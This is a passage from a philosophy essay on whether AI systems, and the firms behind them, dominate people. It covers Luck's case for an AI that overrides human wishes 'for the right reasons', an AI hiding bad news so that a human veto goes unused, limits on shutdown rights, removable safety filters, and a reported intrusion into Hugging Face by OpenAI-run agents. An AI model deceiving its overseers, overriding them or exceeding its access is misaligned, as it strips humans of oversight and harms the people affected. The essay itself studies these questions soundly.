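The third premise also has a gap. If a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, that is a reason not to want one, but stronger reasons could outweigh it. Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly even though planes sometimes crash, but nobody would board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with their release a few days later. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we don't need to work out the odds of getting one. As Luck notes, this assumes that the alternatives are no worse, and people might well board that plane to escape a burning city.

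### Would God dominate us too?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would always know what was best, and nothing irrational would keep it from acting on that knowledge, so it would also be perfectly good. In Luck's example, God must be able to intervene in the world but may never have done so.

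Sparrow's reasons seem to apply equally to God. God's goodness does not take away his power to interfere. Even if he consulted people before interfering, they could not remove him from power, and nobody can look him in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, people who value republican freedom should hope that God does not exist.

Luck's argument addresses people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe he does. Anyone who finds the idea of an all-powerful ruler oppressive can accept the conclusion. Luck therefore adds a case without religion, in which a distant and very benevolent alien civilisation could interfere with us but would do so only if it was right. He finds it suspect to wish that there were no such aliens. They are much like the gentle giant on the hill and raise the same difficulty for republicans.

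Luck rejects the first premise rather than the third, arguing that we should not want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which people use a friendly AI to transform themselves, grow decadent, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops people from doing this. Luck thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us "for the right reasons".

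Luck finds support in Anca Gheaus's work on parents. Gheaus argues that we could not remove parents' power over their children without losing the care and intimacy that children need, so parents should dominate their children as little as good child-rearing allows. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

The story about the aliens shows that it can be good for someone to stop us. Republicans agree, since they want police and courts to stop people from attacking one another. They do not count attacking others as a basic liberty, because not everyone could enjoy it at the same time. They object to the AI because nobody controls it. If humans and aliens had set up a joint court, and the AI could act only on the court's orders, it could save the aliens without dominating anyone.

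Luck could reply that such a court might be impossible, or that the decadent humans would ignore it. We would then have to choose between domination and a massacre, and most of us would choose domination. But domination would still be harmful, even as the lesser evil. Parents' power is also easier to accept because courts can limit it and it normally ends when children grow up.

Luck and Sparrow agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people before it did anything to them. They disagree about how bad this would be, and Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would dominate people only for the right reasons.

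### Could people control something much cleverer than themselves?

Sparrow's argument relies on the claim that people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a more general reason for doubting that they could control one. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Republican theorists want citizens to be able to contest what a government does, but citizens can do this only if they can tell when it has interfered with them arbitrarily.

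Central bankers know more about money than most legislators, but legislators can still judge their record and take their powers away. Rost asks whether people could do the same with a superintelligence that had authority over a limited range of matters. He applies six standards, including accountability and non-domination, and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient, but that addressing domination by something permanently more capable than us would require new theory.

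Rost also says that identifiable human institutions must hold the legal right to shut the system down and have the abilities they need to use it. Suppose a parliament has the legal right to switch off the AI that runs the country's electricity grid, but nobody knows how to run the grid without it anymore. Like the burglar who can turn the dial but does not know the combination, the parliament lacks the knowledge it needs to use its right.

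However, a gap in intelligence does not always produce domination. A chess program can beat every human player without having power over any of them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales makes the related point that even if AI systems gained a great deal of power, it would take a further argument to show that people had lost theirs. A system that became brilliant at designing medicines might leave everyone able to do whatever they could do before.

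People might also keep a veto over an AI and never use it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares this with a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to force a person to act in a certain way if she decides otherwise, but never needs to. She seems just as responsible for her action as she would be if nobody were standing by. If an unused power makes no difference there, it is hard to see why it matters whether people could really have used their veto.

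The paper answers that it depends on who is responsible for people's veto going unused. If people never veto anything because they have no objections, they are still in charge, but they have lost control if the veto goes unused because the AI keeps bad news from them.

*The Veto Variable* also points out that a veto people can use at any time and for any reason is itself an arbitrary power over the AI. If an AI could have a claim against domination, republicans would have to object to the veto too. The paper leaves this question open. It is a difficulty for anyone who thinks machines might one day deserve such protection, because people would have to dominate the AI to keep themselves free of it.

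### Four conditions a capability can be in

Sparrow imagines an AI that can already do whatever it likes. Most disputes are about less complete capabilities. Take the ability to shut down a hospital's computers, which could be in any of four conditions:

- Nobody has built a system that can do it, but someone could.
- A system can do it, but nobody has discovered this.
- The developer knows that the system can do it and restricts access to that function.
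- The system, or someone using it, can do it at will.

In the first condition, the developer is like Ann before she makes her fortune. Pettit would say that the hospital's staff and patients are not yet dominated but might be later. On the probability view, they are less free only in proportion to the chance that someone will build the system and use it against them. On Kolodny's view, a system that does not exist makes nobody inferior. But if the hospital's managers already flatter the head of a firm because of what she may soon be able to do, she may have gained rank before her firm has built anything.

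An undiscovered capability is harder to classify. On Pettit's view, a developer who does not know about it has no power over the hospital yet. But if she could discover it just by typing a request that the system would carry out, she is like the woman who thinks her loaded gun is empty. If finding it would take months of experiments, she does not yet have the power.

It also matters who is unaware of the power. Suppose the system has worked out how to shut down the hospital and no human has noticed. If the system is an agent, it already has that power, because Pettit's awareness requirement applies only to the dominator.

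On Kolodny's view, a capability that nobody knows about subordinates nobody, because no one can welcome or fear it. People can still be subordinated by a capability that does not exist if they believe in it, like the officials in Gogol's *The Government Inspector* who mistake a visitor for the inspector.

A developer who can lift the restriction on a capability whenever she likes has much more power than a stranger who needs her permission to use it. The stranger has only attainable power.

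| | **Republicans** | **Probability view** | **Kolodny** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could be developed** | A risk of domination, but no domination yet | Less freedom in proportion to the chance that someone builds it and uses it | No inferiority, unless people already defer to the likely developer |
| **Undiscovered** | No domination for Pettit; arguably domination if a first attempt would reveal it | Less freedom in proportion to the chance that someone discovers it and uses it | No inferiority |
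| **Known but restricted** | Domination by anyone who can lift the restriction and use the capability with impunity | Less freedom in proportion to the chance that the restriction fails and someone uses it | Inferiority only if people in control exercise or endorse their power, or others submit to them |
| **Usable at will** | Domination, however unlikely its use | Less freedom in proportion to the chance of its use | Inferiority on the same conditions, and only to a human being |

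### Whose power is it?

Suppose a firm has developed an AI system that can shut down a hospital. The firm lets a security company use the system to test the hospital's defences, and the government can order the firm to hand the system over. The power to shut down the hospital could belong to the system, the firm, the security company, the government, or several of them at once.

An AI system can dominate people only if it is an agent. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. It may have ready-made plans for a few situations or make new plans as it goes. The definition does not require consciousness or a body, so a computer system could meet it. To dominate someone, the system would also have to be aware of its power and able to use it at will.

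According to Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, by leaving officials less discretion and protecting people from judgements that depend on an official's mood or hunger. They add that people must be able to challenge the results, since otherwise an algorithm might just pass on the will of whoever made it.

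Sparks and Jayaram seem right about a program that applies a fixed rule to benefit claims. They are less clearly right about a system that chooses its own means and finds another way when something blocks it. If such a system has no will, it endangers the hospital as a flood would, and the hospital's complaint is against whoever released it.

On Kolodny's view, the system cannot subordinate anyone in either case, because only human beings can be anyone's superior. If a superintelligence governed everybody and no human being controlled it, people would have no master in Kolodny's sense, because no other human being would be above them.

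Kolodny could still object to many such regimes, because a hostile AI could take away people's safety against invasion and their resources for a fulfilling life, both of which Kolodny distinguishes from having no master. But Sparrow's AI is friendly. If it kept everyone safe and gave them all they needed, Kolodny would find it hard to explain what was wrong with living under it, whereas republicans could say that people lived by its permission. Pettit's wider range of dominating agents matters most in this case.

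Kolodny might do better to relax his restriction. The restriction is plausible for a bank, but a single robot that gave orders and expected people to bow to it would be much easier to rank in relation to them. How people had to behave towards the robot would seem to matter more than whether it was made of flesh.

Most writers on today's AI systems focus on the power of the companies behind them. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that AI systems in fields such as healthcare put the people who develop and deploy them in a position to dominate everyone else the systems affect. She gives three reasons. Developers and deployers make the important decisions, their systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold them to account, and wider social structures strengthen their position and make it harder for others to challenge them.

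Hamilton gives a small example of how people adapt to such power. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser in case advertisements for rings appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but he already has to plan around what the companies' algorithms may do. His case is trivial compared with that of a wife who hides her opinions from a violent husband, but both change their behaviour to avoid something that may never happen.

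Maas also cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of big technology companies to a loaded gun on a table, where the wrong person could pick it up. It matters who that person is, because the owner of the house can pick up the gun now, while a stranger must first get inside.

In the hospital example, the developer is like the owner of the house. The security company has been let in, and it has whatever power its access gives it until the developer withdraws that access. The state's position depends on whether the firm could refuse its order. If the firm would have to comply, and officials would only have to sign the order, the officials are like the buyer who only has to write a cheque. Republicans would then ask whether citizens control the state, and Kolodny would ask which officials and executives make the decisions. Just as a slave can have more than one master, the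 hospital could have a complaint about both the firm and the state.

### Do removable safeguards count as checks?

Suppose the firm adds a filter that refuses any request to shut down a computer network. The filter is an external check on customers, because they cannot remove it. But if the firm's managers can switch it off whenever they like, for them it is only self-restraint. Republicans would not say that a master had freed his slaves by making a rule never to beat them, because he can also repeal the rule.

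A delay in removing the filter makes little difference. If the firm needed three months to retrain the system, it could not shut down the hospital this afternoon. But if nobody could stop the retraining, the firm would already control whether it could shut down the hospital in three months, as Ann does when she can predict share prices.

A firm with a removable filter does not automatically dominate the hospital, because other things may hold it back. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime, employees might report it, and customters might leave. Pettit allows that pressures like these can sometimes be enough. In that case, the hospital is protected by those pressures rather than by the filter, and the protection will be weak if the managers could hide the attack or if the government that ought to prosecute them had asked for it.

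Comparing two firms that pose the same risk to the hospital shows what an outside check adds. The first can lift its filter without anyone's agreement, and nothing else would stop it from attacking the hospital. Its managers are decent people, and the chance that they will attack in a given year is 0.1 per cent. The second firm's managers are less scrupulous, and the chance that they will want to attack in a given year is 10 per cent. But the firm needs an independent regulator to unlock its filter, and the regulator would fail to stop an attack only 1 per cent of the time. The risk to the hospital is therefore also 0.1 per cent (10% × 1%).

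On the probability view, the two firms reduce the hospital's freedom equally. Republicans prefer the second arrangement, because the hospital does not have to rely on the managers' decency. They would have less reason to prefer it if the firm could dismiss the regulator, or if the regulator could not understand what it was approving. Because of this last possibility, Rost's worry about very capable systems applies even to well-designed institutions.

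### Two events of 2026

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also said in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards.

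These functions are known, but most customers can use them only with OpenAI's consent. The testers already hold whatever power their access gives them. OpenAI's own position depends on whether it can lift the restrictions at will. Its plan to relax them suggests that it has a good deal of control over them, but we can't tell from this whether it could misuse the functions with impunity. By limiting access, OpenAI exercised power over what its customers could do with the model, not over the people whom someone might attack with it.

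In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents must have had this capability before they used it, although one success does not show how reliably they could do it again.

The intrusion alone does not establish whose power was used. If the agents had no will of their own, Hugging Face may be able to complain that OpenAI failed to control them, but not that the agents dominated it. If they did have a will, republicans could say that the agents themselves interfered. Kolodny would say that the intrusion made no human being anyone's superior unless that person exercised or endorsed the power behind it, or someone submitted to them. He could still treat the intrusion as an invasion of property.

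Neither event settles whether unused power makes people unfree. Carter and Kramer could take the intrusion as evidence that such interference is more likely than people had thought, and the limits on Astra as a way of making it less likely. Republicans could say that both events concern a power that existed before anyone used it. The two sides could agree about what the systems can do and how likely anyone is to use them, and still disagree about whether people have a complaint when the chance of use is close to zero.
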